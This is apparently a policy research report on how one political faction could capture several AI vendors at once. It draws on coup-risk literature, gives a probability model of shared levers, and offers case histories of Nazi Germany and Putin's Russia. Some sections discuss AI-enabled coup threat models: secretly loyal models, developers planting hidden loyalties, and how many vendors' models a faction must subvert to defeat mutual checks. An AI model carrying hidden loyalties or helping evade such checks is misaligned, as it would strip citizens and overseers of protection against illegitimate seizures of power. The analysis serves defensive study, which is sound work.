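# Capture of several AI vendors at once by one political faction

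## What it means to capture several AI vendors at once

Governments now do part of their military, intelligence and office work with AI models from a few companies. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, reported that the US Department of Defense had picked Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to develop AI workflows for national security missions. A state that buys from four companies depends less on any one of them. Some researchers also hope that, if each company can refuse, nobody will be able to turn all of the government's systems to one illegitimate purpose.

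That second benefit disappears if a political faction can direct the companies together. They may keep separate owners, managers and brands and still do whatever the faction wants. In this report, a vendor is a company that develops frontier AI models (the most capable of their time) and supplies them to a government or its contractors. A faction is a group inside or around a government that acts to gain or keep power for itself.

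### Why buy from several suppliers

The political argument comes from *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote for Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy. The paper asks governments to buy AI for critical systems from multiple independent providers. It reasons that even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and a workforce, and any of them may refuse to cooperate. One of its examples is the "Saturday Night Massacre" of October 1973, when President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned rather than do it, and his deputy refused too. The paper also cites soldiers who would not help with coups and employees who exposed their companies' wrongdoing.

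A few refusals can matter a great deal. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's work to describe a military coup as a problem of expectations. Few officers want to fight other units of their own army, so each tries to join the side they expect to win. Plotters with a tenth of the army can win if they storm the right buildings, announce on the radio that the generals are with them, and nobody contradicts them. An audible refusal at that moment can make the announcement less believable.

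A government could use AI to replace soldiers and officials who might refuse orders with systems trained to obey one leader, and it could do so openly. "AI-Enabled Coups" describes a scenario in which a head of state, amid tension with a rival power, insists that military robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the president, and leave open which prevails when the two conflict. The paper also warns that a developer's chief executive could hide loyalties in a model, and that a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems. All of this presupposes AI far more capable than anything that existed when the paper was written, in April 2025.

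Buying from several AI developers would restore some of the protection against coups that automation removes. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, asked Davidson whether any weapons maker had ever staged a coup with its own products. Davidson knew of none and suggested two reasons: soldiers have to operate the weapons, and several manufacturers would have to collude. Autonomous weapons remove the need for soldiers, but having several AI developers keeps the need for collusion and lets one developer's models monitor another's. The weapons makers also need to avoid all relying on the same developer's AI to design their systems, because that developer could subvert them all.

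Forethought presents the several-provider rule mainly as a defence against a treacherous supplier. A faction in government is a different problem because it can make the vendors corrupt their own models instead of doing so in secret. Forethought relies on contracts to prevent this, arguing that a government cannot unilaterally change the terms of service for the AI it buys. It concedes, however, that a powerful leader might remove many of the protections it proposes. The argument about contracts also holds only as long as the vendor is in a position to insist on the terms.

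Governments have a nearly opposite reason for spreading their purchases, which is to avoid depending on one vendor. In National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), signed in June 2026, President Trump faulted earlier administrations for having "fostered dangerous dependencies on single vendors" (quoted in Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution*, 2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) announced the rapid adoption of models from multiple vendors, with clear accountability under the constitutional chain of command. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said: "Overreliance on one vendor is never a good thing" (Business Today, *US military expands Google AI partnership for classified work*). A Federal News Network commentary, *The Pentagon is rewriting how it buys AI* (2026), went further and described the policy as a safeguard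 against concentrated power in private hands.

A military that might lose a supplier in the middle of a war has good reason to adopt this policy. But the policy protects the government against its vendors by making each of them replaceable, and the easier a vendor is to replace, the less its refusal hinders whoever made the demand.

### Capture and what resembles it

A faction captures a vendor by bringing it under its direction, so that the vendor can no longer refuse the faction's demands. A vendor can refuse, in this sense, only if it can decline a demand and survive as a business, with its leaders still free and in post. A company whose chief executive can say no only by going to prison does not meet that test. A captured vendor can remain nominally independent, meaning that its ownership and management are still separate on paper. Many German firms under the Nazi government, and many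 Russian ones under Vladimir Putin, stayed in private hands while their owners lost much of their freedom to refuse.

Regulation, unlike capture, binds a whole class of companies by published rules. A company can contest the rules in court and make its own decisions about anything they don't cover. Nationalisation openly transfers ownership to the state. When the British government took over the coal industry in 1947, it acted under a statute that provided for compensation, and the public knew that the mines were no longer independent firms. A faction could also abuse a nationalised AI company, but the public would at least not be relying on it as a separate safeguard. The older term "regulatory capture" describes influence in the opposite direction, where an industry gains control over the officials who should supervise it. Both can happen at once, since a vendor may help write a government's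 AI policy and also depend on that government too heavily to refuse it.

Capture is hardest to distinguish from lawful civilian control of the military. Elected officials set military policy, and a supplier does not defend democracy merely by overriding them. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, drew this lesson from Anthropic's refusal to loosen its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) quotes him as arguing that one company cannot hold the rules and policies of the US military. A critic in War on the Rocks agreed that leaving such decisions to companies is problematic, but objected that the Pentagon cannot yet verify for itself what vendors deliver and that its policy now rewards vendors that impose fewer limits. A government may drop a supplier whose conditions it dislikes, but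 the public may still have an interest in suppliers being able to set conditions.

Four questions help with the hard cases. Is the government's direction to the vendor lawful, and if not, could a court stop it in time? Does the government apply it evenly, under a rule stated beforehand, or does it pick its targets? Does the direction help a faction keep power, or does it serve a purpose the next government might share? Can the vendor still refuse?

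Full capture requires bad answers to both of the last two questions. Much ordinary law is compulsory, so the loss of a choice proves little by itself, and a faction has captured nobody if every vendor can refuse its demands. Lawfulness and evenness serve more as evidence of motive, which is hard to observe directly. A government that singles out its critics, for example, reveals something about its motives. Lawfulness in particular cannot settle the matter, because a faction that controls the legislature can pass whatever law it needs.

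President Biden's executive order of October 2023 is a clear example of regulation rather than capture. It required developers of models trained with more than a stated amount of computation to report safety test results to the government. Developers could not simply decline, but the threshold applied to everyone and the information had an evident public use.

Mondaq's legal summary of NSPM-11, *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, describes two relevant provisions. Agencies must write contracts so that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system the government relies on, and they must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policies. A government may choose its suppliers, and a commander has an obvious reason not to want an outsider to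 switch off a system during an operation. The terms cover every vendor, though "pattern of conduct" leaves officials much more discretion than a numerical threshold would. The memorandum also bars national security agencies from using AI to censor free speech or carry out unlawful surveillance, and many governments would share its stated purpose. A vendor with enough other customers can survive losing the contracts. On these facts, the memorandum is hard bargaining by a large customer and is not evidence of a faction at work. That judgment would change if officials used the "pattern of conduct" clause against companies that had declined to help a party stay in office, or if losing a contract led to the loss of commercial customers or a prosecution.

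### Four kinds of demand

What a faction wants from vendors determines how many of them it has to capture.

A faction may want a vendor to supply a model for something the vendor would otherwise refuse. It needs only one willing vendor with a good enough model. Nixon found a willing official on his third attempt, when the solicitor general, next in line at the Justice Department, dismissed the prosecutor. By May 2026, after its break with Anthropic, the Pentagon had agreements with seven other companies to deploy their products on classified networks, according to The Indian Express' *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic*. The refusal still slowed the department. Staff told Reuters that they were reluctant to give up tools they thought superior. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September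 that the migration was close to complete on the classified side, but in late October Toh and Mullins still found it unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate replacement. A lone refusal therefore delays a faction that wants a model supplied, and the length of the delay depends on how much better the refuser's model is than the alternatives.

The faction may want vendors to stop supplying a particular target, such as an opposition party, a newspaper or a regional government. To cut the target off completely, it would have to capture every vendor the target could switch to. Even then, the target may have a copy of an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights (the numbers learned in training), and no vendor can withdraw that copy. In the short run, capturing one vendor may be enough, because an organisation that has built its work around that vendor's model could lose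 the few weeks before an election while it moves to another.

A third demand is to alter the model so that it favours the faction, conceals something from auditors or obeys a particular person. One altered model compromises whatever runs on it. Disabling a mutual check takes more altered models, and how many depends on the check's design. Suppose models from four vendors review each order to a fleet of autonomous weapons. If any one model can block the order, the faction needs all four vendors. If three approvals are enough, it needs three. If the models only advise, and the weapons they guard do nothing when the advice conflicts, the faction might need only one vendor that controls some weapons of its own. Davidson likewise said in the AXRP interview that a secretly loyal tenth of the systems could suffice if the other nine-tenths default to inaction in a constitutional crisis. Variety among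 suppliers protects against such a coup only if the uncaptured systems, or the people in charge of them, actively resist it.

The last demand is that vendors hand over information or model weights. To get one person's records, the faction needs the vendor that person uses, and to get a picture of the whole population, it needs most vendors. For weights, one strong vendor is enough, and the demand has to succeed only once, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The faction can then run and retrain its copy without the vendor's permission, and the vendor can withhold only updates.

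### The arithmetic of a shared lever

A faction sometimes needs to capture every vendor, for example when any one of four models can trigger a check. The argument for using several suppliers then depends on multiplying the probabilities that each vendor yields to pressure. If each of the four yields with probability 0.3, independently of the others, all four yield with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081, which is less than 1%.

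Now give the faction one lever that moves all the vendors together, and suppose it works with probability 0.2. If it fails, the vendors decide separately as before. Writing *q* for the lever's chance of success, *p* for each vendor's separate chance of yielding and *n* for the number of vendors:

P(all yield) = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *p*ⁿ

With four vendors this comes to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0081, or about 0.21, roughly 25 times the earlier figure. With eight it is still about 0.20. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If backup generators are all in the same basement, a flood disables all of them, however many there are.

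| Vendors | All yield, no shared lever | All yield, shared lever | At least one yields, no shared lever | At least one yields, shared lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.0081 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.00007 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The two right-hand columns apply to demands to supply a model or surrender weights, which a single vendor can satisfy. More vendors make the faction's task easier here, because it needs only one of them to comply. On these numbers, a state that goes from four suppliers to eight gains almost no protection against a shared lever and raises the faction's chance of finding a compliant company from about 0.8 to 0.95.

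The result barely changes if each vendor's overall chance of yielding is held at 0.3, instead of rising to 0.44 when the lever is added. The separate chance then has to fall to 0.125, and the probability that all four yield is still 0.20, compared with 0.21 originally. Weakening the lever lowers that probability far more than adding vendors does. Halving the lever's chance of success to 0.1 reduces the original figure to about 0.11. The figure falls further, to about 0.07, if the lever keeps its original strength but can move only three of the vendors and the fourth always decides for itself.

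All these probabilities are invented, because nobody has measured how often AI vendors yield. The model is useful only for showing how the result depends on them. It assumes that vendors are alike, that each yields completely or not at all, and that the faction tries once. A faction that could try every year for four years, with the same independent odds each time, would succeed at least once with probability 0.59. The model also leaves out how vendors influence one another. If one company yields, the next may be more likely to, while an open refusal may encourage the others to refuse or lead courts and customers to support them.

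Counting *n* is also harder than it looks, because the vendors do different jobs. Of the eight companies Federal News Network lists, OpenAI and Google provide frontier models, Reflection provides open-weight models, Nvidia provides computing hardware, SpaceX provides connectivity, and Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon's cloud arm handle deployment. Only the model developers could check one another's models. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported in August that the department had placed three rival models side by side for its staff. The three compete for the same customer, which also controls the portal.

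## How the Nazi government brought German industry under direction

After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the Nazis subordinated Germany's institutions to their party, a process they called *Gleichschaltung* ("coordination" or "bringing into line"). Within months they had replaced the elected governments of the German states, abolished the trade unions and rival parties, and put loyal people in charge of professional bodies and even choirs. Large companies were less visibly affected, and most kept their owners. Richard Evans's *The Third Reich in Power* describes a leadership that preferred tough control of a market economy to nationalisation. The government still got most of what it wanted from companies by controlling what they needed to operate and by punishing a few as a warning to the rest.

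### From donations to decrees, 1933 to 1936

Industrialists first dealt with the new government as donors. On 20 February 1933, two weeks before a parliamentary election, some two dozen of them met Hitler at the Berlin residence of Hermann Göring, then president of parliament. Hitler told them that private enterprise could not survive in a democracy. Göring said that the coming election would surely be the last for ten years and probably for a hundred. Hjalmar Schacht, who took over the central bank the following month, then asked for three million Reichsmarks for the campaign. The chemical combine IG Farben alone gave 400,000. Adam Tooze, in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), treats the meeting as a notorious case of big business helping Hitler to set up his dictatorship. Henry Turner had argued in *German Big Business and the Rise of Hitler* (1985) that large companies gave the Nazis much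 less before Hitler took office than is popularly believed. The two accounts are compatible, since big business on the whole could have done little to finance Hitler's rise even though many firms paid to keep him in power once he was in office.

Hitler offered the donors an end to the political left, which most of them wanted. Of everything industry did for the regime in peacetime, this gift most directly affected its hold on power. But it is a poor example of capture, because the regime did not yet have much control over the firms and the donors could have refused.

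Their main lobby, the Reich Association of German Industry, lost its independence that spring. On 1 April Otto Wagener, a Nazi economic official, came to its offices with party men and demanded that it dismiss its managing director and its Jewish officials and take in Nazi representatives. The association's president, Gustav Krupp von Bohlen und Halbach, gave way and reorganised it. He wanted Ernst Poensgen, a senior manager at Vereinigte Stahlwerke, the largest German steel company, to head one of its new main groups. Poensgen recalled in *Hitler and the Ruhr Industrialists*, a short memoir he wrote in 1945, that the party blocked him, and that Schacht appointed him head of the steel producers' group some years later despite the party's protest. The party could therefore block industry's choice of spokesmen, though a strong enough minister could overrule it.

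The government's treatment of Hugo Junkers, the aircraft manufacturer, was the first warning to other industrialists. Junkers resisted its calls to convert his two companies from civil to military production. In Tooze's account, air ministry officials threatened to prosecute him for treason in order to take first his patents and then control of his firms. Evans writes that Junkers had to sell the state his majority interest in both by the end of 1933. The state briefly nationalised them after he died in 1935.

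Other measures reached whole industries. A law of July 1933 let the economics minister force firms into cartels with common prices and quotas, and forbid anyone to build new plant. Established producers stood to gain because this kept newcomers out. But Evans explains that the ministry also insisted on cartels in key industries because they made war production easier to direct and monitor. A law of February 1934 prepared the way for compulsory trade groups. Within four months of becoming acting economics minister that August, Schacht had enrolled every firm in one of seven Reich Groups. Until then, a company could leave its trade association if it disliked the association's policies.

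Synthetic petrol shows how the government combined inducement and compulsion. In December 1933 IG Farben agreed to make about 300,000 tons a year from coal, and the state guaranteed to buy it for ten years. The producers of lignite, or brown coal, were less willing to invest in the process. In 1934 Schacht issued a decree that made them pay for a joint company, Braunkohle-Benzin AG (Brabag). They remained private firms and owned Brabag, but they could no longer choose whether to invest in it.

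The Four Year Plan gave Göring general authority over such decisions. Germany had too little foreign currency to import food, consumer goods and the materials for rearmament all at once. Schacht wanted to rearm more slowly. Hitler refused. In a memorandum that Göring read to the cabinet on 4 September 1936, he demanded an economy fit for war within four years. A decree of 18 October gave Göring control of a new organisation whose departments included raw materials, labour, prices and foreign exchange.

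In his 2008 lecture *Corporate Freedom of Action in Nazi Germany*, Peter Hayes, a historian of German companies, argues that controls that began with foreign trade in 1933 and 1934 had grown by 1938 into state rationing of every factor of production. Officials allocated the permits, steel and workers that a firm needed to build. This gave the government the same means of control over firms with quite different owners.

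### The steel producers' protest of 1937

German steel mills relied largely on imported iron ore. Swedish and Spanish ore cost less than low-grade German ore, but buying it used up foreign currency, and Hitler did not want a war economy that depended on imports. The government therefore pressed the steel firms of the Ruhr to mine and smelt German ore, especially from the Salzgitter district. The firms thought it a bad investment and refused. Alexander Donges, in *Economic Rationality and State-Owned Companies in Nazi Germany*, attributes their refusal to excessive risk. The two sides also disagreed about whether the ore had to be concentrated before smelting. Poensgen and his colleagues in the steel industry wanted to concentrate it, while Paul Pleiger, an official in the raw-materials office, believed that the furnaces could smelt it untreated.

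The threats started well before the open quarrel. L. M. Stallbaumer (1999), in *Between Coercion and Cooperation*, a study of the steel and coal magnate Friedrich Flick, notes that one of Hitler's economic advisers had raised the possibility of forcible measures with Ruhr industrialists as early as February 1935. In December 1936 Göring declared that owners unwilling to exploit their mines would have to sell them to people who would. He demanded more capacity from the producers at a meeting on 17 March 1937, according to German History in Documents and Images (GHDI), an online collection of historical sources. Poensgen remembered that the two sides then signed an agreement to raise output, and that Göring upset it in June by announcing a state company, the Reichswerke Hermann Göring, which would mine and smelt the ore itself. Stallbaumer dates the announcement to July. Firms with ore fields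 at Salzgitter had to exchange them for a minority shareholding.

Poensgen and Albert Vögler, also of Vereinigte Stahlwerke, organised the protest with Schacht's support from inside the government. As central banker, Schacht had to satisfy himself about the project's finances, and he said he could still veto it. He asked Poensgen to write a memorandum giving the industry's view. Göring knew about this almost from the start through hidden microphones, telephone taps and an informer among the industrialists. He invited Poensgen and Vögler to his country house, heard their objections and warned them not to trust Schacht too much.

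Flick seems to have been the first to make his own arrangements. At a meeting of steel producers at his company's Berlin office that summer, he argued that the government would not change its mind. He later testified before the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, the American court that tried him after the war, that he had proposed that the producers build three blast furnaces themselves and "put up a show". Meanwhile, his associate Otto Steinbrinck was negotiating with Pleiger over the transfer of Flick's ore fields. On 13 August 1937, Göring wrote to thank Flick for a satisfactory agreement and to praise him "in contrast to other leaders" of the industry. The prosecution later used this letter, *Letter from Goering to Defendant Flick*, as evidence of an alliance between industry and the state.

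Stallbaumer's reading is more cautious. Flick kept attending Poensgen's meetings, and on 20 August he was still proposing that the producers offer Göring a joint enterprise of their own. Flick disapproved of the Reichswerke, but he thought Poensgen's draft too contentious and did not want to fight over the freedom of private enterprise in general. He was keeping both options open, so Poensgen was relying on a man who was already close to a separate settlement.

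By late August Poensgen thought he had won. He had persuaded the firms to offer new blast furnaces in the memorandum's conclusion, and Göring's state secretary had agreed to a summary of it. The producers met in Düsseldorf the next day to sign, but by his account nine-tenths of them refused and gave no plausible reason. He withdrew the memorandum and asked Schacht to relieve him of his post. Schacht told him to wait, because it would look like obstruction if they both left at the same time.

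Poensgen learned the reason eight weeks later, when the industrialist Peter Klöckner mentioned a telegram from Göring. Poensgen and Vögler had never heard of it. Pleiger then told them that someone from one of the firms had telephoned early on the day of the meeting to report a memorandum against the Reichswerke. Göring had ordered the arrest of those involved. Pleiger had talked him out of it and sent the firms a telegram instead, saying the memorandum amounted to sabotage and asking them not to sign it. Göring later told Poensgen he had received a reply saying they would not have signed anyway.

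The word "sabotage" carried a specific threat. Hayes writes that Göring broke the steel firms' resistance by bluntly indicating that he would use the laws against economic sabotage on leaders who opposed him. This let him threaten individuals, whatever legal protection their companies had. The secrecy also mattered, because each firm that received the telegram had to decide without knowing what the others would do. For eight weeks, none of them told the two organisers why it had dropped out. Poensgen says he told Göring, "I would have shown this telegram to my worst enemy."

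Most of this last part rests on Poensgen alone, and he had reasons to dramatise it. He was writing from memory, after an air raid had destroyed his papers, to rebut the charge that the Ruhr had backed Hitler. His memoir also states that the only industrial subsidy to Hitler he knew of was a 100,000-mark loan that was never paid out, although Vögler, his close colleague, had attended the meeting of 20 February 1933. But Stallbaumer's account agrees with the main points: a warning about sabotage, a final draft that Flick and several others would not sign, and a rapid collapse. She adds that nobody can know what Göring would have done if they had signed.

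The memorandum accepted that Germany should smelt more of its own ore and argued about who should build the furnaces, so signing it would hardly have been an act of resistance to Nazism. Göring had discussed its contents with the people who wrote it. He could still treat it as a crime once it seemed likely to become a joint statement, and the firms evidently believed that he might.

The firms that accommodated Göring gained little security. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, he demanded a majority of the shares in an Austrian mining company that belonged to Vereinigte Stahlwerke. Poensgen's side offered half, and when Göring insisted on 51 per cent, they sold him their whole stake. By 1944, as GHDI notes, the Reichswerke was the largest steel company in Europe.

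Flick went on to profit from persecution. In January 1938, after weeks of lobbying by Flick's firm, Göring authorised him to negotiate for the lignite holdings of the Petscheks, a Jewish family, but kept the right to distribute the property himself. Stallbaumer found little evidence, apart from the timing, that the authorisation was a reward for Flick's conduct in 1937. When the Reichswerke later wanted Flick's own hard-coal mines in exchange for part of the Petscheks' lignite, officials threatened to expropriate the mines without compensation.

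### How free the firms were

Historians disagree about how typical such episodes were. *Soviet and Nazi economic planning in the 1930s* (Temin 1991) took up an older comparison between the German and Soviet economies. *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy* (Buchheim and Scherner 2006) argues that private property in German industry was far more than a formality. Despite rationing and licences, firms had ample scope to decide what to produce and where to invest. Even for war-related projects, the state generally respected freedom of contract and offered firms a choice of terms. Buchheim and Scherner explain this partly by the regime's belief that private owners had an incentive to be efficient.

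The steel dispute partly supports their view. The Ruhr firms refused to develop the low-grade ore at their own risk, and in the end Göring had the state build the works. He took the firms' ore fields and, according to Poensgen, made the mine owners buy shares in the new company, but he did not make them run it.

Hayes accepts that the regime preferred inducements, but objects that Buchheim and Scherner leave out what executives expected to happen if they declined. In his account, the rest of industry learned from Junkers, Brabag and the Salzgitter ore fields what the regime could do, after which the regime needed open force less often. When officials set up an oil company in 1941 to exploit conquered eastern Europe, with its policy under state control, the private partners simply paid in their shares.

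Hayes's best evidence comes from private documents. On 20 October 1938 a small group of industrialists met to discuss Göring's demand that they raise export earnings by a billion Reichsmarks. Göring had said that if they failed, he would appoint a commissioner with power to seize whole branches of business. An unsigned record of the meeting, which Hayes thinks Poensgen wrote, concludes that expropriation would become unavoidable if industry gave the state cause for complaint. If Hayes is right about the author, the organiser of the 1937 protest by then mainly wanted to avoid provoking another seizure. The following year the government appointed a commissioner for coal who could dictate output.

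Usually, though, the penalty for declining was milder than seizure. When IG Farben was slow to expand its output of synthetic fibres, the government promoted five regional firms to compete with it. In a letter of October 1940, Farben's managers argued for joining an aluminium scheme in occupied Norway because the Reichswerke might otherwise do so and then move into magnesium as well. Such letters don't prove that fear alone drove the managers, because those who wanted to expand could use the threat of state competition to win over a hesitant chairman. Hayes himself describes division heads at Farben and the chemical firm Degussa who sided with government agencies against their chairmen's efforts to economise.

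Tooze puts more weight on this willingness than on fear, and stresses how much of the expertise the new control agencies needed came from industry. Johannes Eckell, who ruled on building permits for the chemical industry, was a former Farben employee. In early 1939 Degussa asked him for permission to build a sodium plant and a hydrogen peroxide plant, which it considered vital to its future. He delayed both until 1942, and Degussa concluded that it had lost its lead in sodium to Farben. Hayes uses the case to support his second main point, that a study of the contracts firms declined will miss the projects the state never let them begin.

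In *Big Steel and World War II*, Tim Schanetzky considers corporate freedom of action still controversial, even after a wave of research on the steel companies. Historians disagree partly because they study different firms and years. Hayes limits his case to big business, allows that Buchheim and Scherner may be right about smaller companies, and says that the controls became almost airtight only from 1942. The records also show freedom more clearly than coercion, because a refused contract leaves a record of the refusal, while a contract that a firm accepted out of fear looks the same on paper as one it wanted.

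Both sides write mostly about commercial refusals, such as declining to build a plant or holding out for a better price. In peacetime a company could often refuse in these ways, though its market position suffered somewhat. This does not show whether a company could have financed an opposition newspaper or kept Jewish directors against the party's wishes. By 1937 there was no legal opposition left to supply. Göring could also decide whether a refusal counted as commercial or political, as the steel producers found when he treated a commercial objection as sabotage.

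Foreign ownership gave companies limited protection. Turner's later book on General Motors, which Hayes cites, covers the company's German subsidiary, Opel. Opel's managers reported a veiled threat of confiscation in 1936. In the autumn of 1939, the American managers left Opel's board and agreed to let it make parts for German bombers to prevent a takeover by Junkers, which the air ministry controlled by then.

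The regime's respect for property depended on who owned it. One branch of the Petschek family refused to sell its mines to anyone, and officials from several ministries spent months looking for a legal way to take them before settling on alleged tax offences. Stallbaumer writes that they hesitated because open confiscation might alarm the public and bring lawsuits from foreign and "Aryan" investors. This supports Buchheim and Scherner's view that the regime saw practical value in property rights, though those rights did little to protect an owner it had decided to ruin.

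Individual business leaders who turned against the regime had the least protection. Fritz Thyssen, a steel magnate who had backed Hitler before 1933, came to reject his economic policies and the persecution of Jews and churches. Poensgen recalled that for several years officials chose to overlook what Thyssen said in public. On 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, Thyssen telegraphed Hitler that he was against any war, and then left the country. He was arrested in the south of France the next year and sent to a concentration camp. Other executives lost only their posts. Paul Reusch, who ran the Gutehoffnungshütte engineering and steel group, was forced out under party pressure during the war, and the company kept producing without him.

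## How Putin subordinated Russia's oligarchs

When Vladimir Putin won the Russian presidency in March 2000, a few men owned most of the country's large private companies, and two of them also controlled national television channels. Russians called these men oligarchs, businessmen rich enough to influence national politics. *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (Guriev and Rachinsky, 2005) traced who owned some 1,700 large firms in the summer of 2003. It found that 22 private owners or groups of partners controlled 39 per cent of the firms' sales, and that oligarchs accounted for 72 per cent of sales in the oil industry. By 2004 hardly any oligarchs would oppose the Kremlin in public. Putin had taken property from only a few, but the rest knew that prosecutors could bring much the same charges against them.

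### Property open to challenge

The oligarchs were vulnerable because of how they had acquired their companies. In the "loans-for-shares" auctions of the mid-1990s, the government pledged controlling stakes in oil and metals companies in return for loans it never meant to repay. The banker running each auction shut out other bidders and awarded himself the stake, usually for slightly more than a very low reserve price. Guriev and Rachinsky point out that most of the 22 did not get their companies this way. Still, few of them could welcome an investigation. Tompson (2005) notes in *Putin and the 'Oligarchs'* that almost any significant Russian business had reason to fear scrutiny of its taxes, its origins or its dealings with officials. Oil producers, banks and telephone companies also depended on state licences.

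The public was unlikely to object. In a July 2003 poll, 88 per cent of respondents said that all large fortunes had been made illegally, and 77 per cent wanted the privatisations wholly or partly reconsidered. Although the owners were rivals in different industries, they shared this vulnerability, so the government could put pressure on all of them in the same way.

Putin also had legitimate reasons to want the oligarchs to have less power. They had placed allies in ministries and parliament who could block tax bills the oligarchs disliked, and their television channels had campaigned for rival sides in the 1999 parliamentary election. A president could try to collect taxes and stop businessmen from buying laws without building a dictatorship.

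### Gusinsky, Berezovsky and the television channels

Vladimir Gusinsky had backed Putin's opponents. His company, Media-MOST, controlled the NTV channel, the radio station Ekho Moskvy, a daily newspaper and a news magazine, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *European Court of Human Rights condemns Russia in media case*. Media-MOST also owed money to Gazprom, the state-controlled gas monopoly. On 13 June 2000 Gusinsky went to the prosecutor's office, which had summoned him as a witness in another case. An investigator there jailed him on suspicion of defrauding the state of a broadcasting business worth $10 million.

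While Gusinsky was in prison for three days, the acting press minister, Mikhail Lesin, offered to have the charges dropped if he sold Media-MOST to Gazprom at a price Gazprom would set. Gusinsky signed the agreement on 20 July, for $300 million and the cancellation of $473 million of debt. An annex, which Lesin also signed, made the sale conditional on the end of the prosecution and required the company's shareholders and executives not to make statements that might discredit state institutions. Six days later the investigator closed the case, citing the transfer of shares to a state-controlled company as a sign of repentance. Gusinsky left the country that day. Media-MOST repudiated the agreement, saying it had been signed under duress. At Gazprom's request, prosecutors opened a new case over the company's loans. Spain refused to extradite Gusinsky in April 2001, but Gazprom still took control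 of NTV that month.

Gusinsky won at the European Court of Human Rights three years later. *Case of Gusinskiy v. Russia* (2004) accepted that investigators had reasonable grounds to suspect him of fraud, but found his detention unlawful, partly because an amnesty for holders of state decorations should have ended the case. It also found that the authorities had detained him partly to intimidate him into selling. Russia had not disputed that the annex tied the sale to the criminal case. The court ordered Russia to pay €88,000 in legal costs, but Gazprom kept the channel.

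Boris Berezovsky, unlike Gusinsky, had helped Putin into office. He held 49 per cent of ORT, the most widely watched channel, and the state held the rest. He and Putin fell out within months, and in July 2000 Berezovsky gave up his seat in parliament to build what he called a constructive opposition. In August ORT attacked Putin's handling of the loss of the submarine *Kursk* and its crew of 118. Berezovsky then published an open letter claiming that a senior Kremlin official had given him two weeks to surrender his shares or be treated as Gusinsky had been. He went into exile and sold the shares to Roman Abramovich, an oil magnate on much better terms with the Kremlin. The Moscow Times' *You Shouldn't Lie, Mr. Berezovsky* (2012) gives the price as $170 million.

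Berezovsky's account alone does not prove coercion. He later sued Abramovich in London for more than $5 billion, claiming that threats had forced him to sell his interest in the oil company Sibneft for $1.3 billion. In 2012 the judge found that Abramovich had made no threats, express or implied, according to the Kyiv Post's *Abramovich defeats unreliable Berezovsky in court*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Roman Abramovich prevails in Russian oligarch court battle* reported that she also rejected the claim that Putin and his chief of staff had threatened Berezovsky into giving up Sibneft.

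The other oligarchs wrote to Putin on Gusinsky's behalf in June 2000, but did little else to help either man. Tompson thinks they did not feel threatened. Both men owned news media and seemed to run their businesses to serve their politics, so the others could tell themselves they were different.

### The July 2000 bargain

In July the pressure spread to owners who had no television channels. Dikun gives the dates in *The Kremlin Changes the Oligarchs' Diapers … for Which They Thank the President*. On 10 July a deputy prosecutor general wrote to Vladimir Potanin that his bank had underpaid by $140 million for its stake in the metals company Norilsk Nickel, and that he could avoid legal action by paying at once. The next day the tax police accused managers of the oil company Lukoil of evading tax on about $500 million. A case against the carmaker AvtoVAZ followed on 12 July.

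Then the pressure eased. Putin met Potanin, and federal prosecutors settled the Norilsk matter out of court. A private meeting with Putin helped Lukoil's head quell rumours that he was about to be arrested. Tompson calls this a "catch-and-release" campaign, which showed each man that he was vulnerable and that the president could protect him or stop protecting him.

The businessmen wanted to know how Putin would treat them. They asked for a meeting themselves, Lambroschini (2000) reported from Moscow for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. Boris Nemtsov, the liberal politician who arranged it, had drafted an agreement under which the businessmen would obey the law while the state reformed its own officials and suspended investigations. The Kremlin refused to sign any agreement. On 28 July 2000 Putin met privately with 21 businessmen, who did not include Gusinsky or Berezovsky.

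In the usual account, Putin told the oligarchs that they could keep their wealth if they stayed out of politics. Nobody wrote such a bargain down. The official record covers only his opening remarks, and everything else comes from people who were at the meeting. By their accounts, he ruled out a general review of the privatisations but said that investigators would pursue specific violations. Guriev and Rachinsky nevertheless treat the bargain as a real offer, citing a poll taken a week later in which 57 per cent of Russians knew about it. Tompson once believed in a lasting settlement too, but he came to regard it as a political myth and concluded that the tycoons heard a promise because they badly wanted one.

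If there was a bargain, its vagueness favoured Putin. Under Nemtsov's charter, owners would have known what they could still refuse. Without it, Putin could decide after the fact what counted as politics, and no court or parliament was strong enough to make him keep his side of the bargain. The Jamestown Foundation's *…But the Earth Fails to Move* reports that one participant, the industrialist Kakha Bendukidze, said afterwards that the "institutional basis" for the tycoons' fear had not gone away.

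### Yukos

Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the main owner of the oil company Yukos, financed at least two opposition parties and criticised official corruption to Putin's face. He was also planning to sell a large stake in Yukos, newly merged with Sibneft, to an American oil company. The authorities arrested his business partner Platon Lebedev in early July 2003 and Khodorkovsky himself on 25 October.

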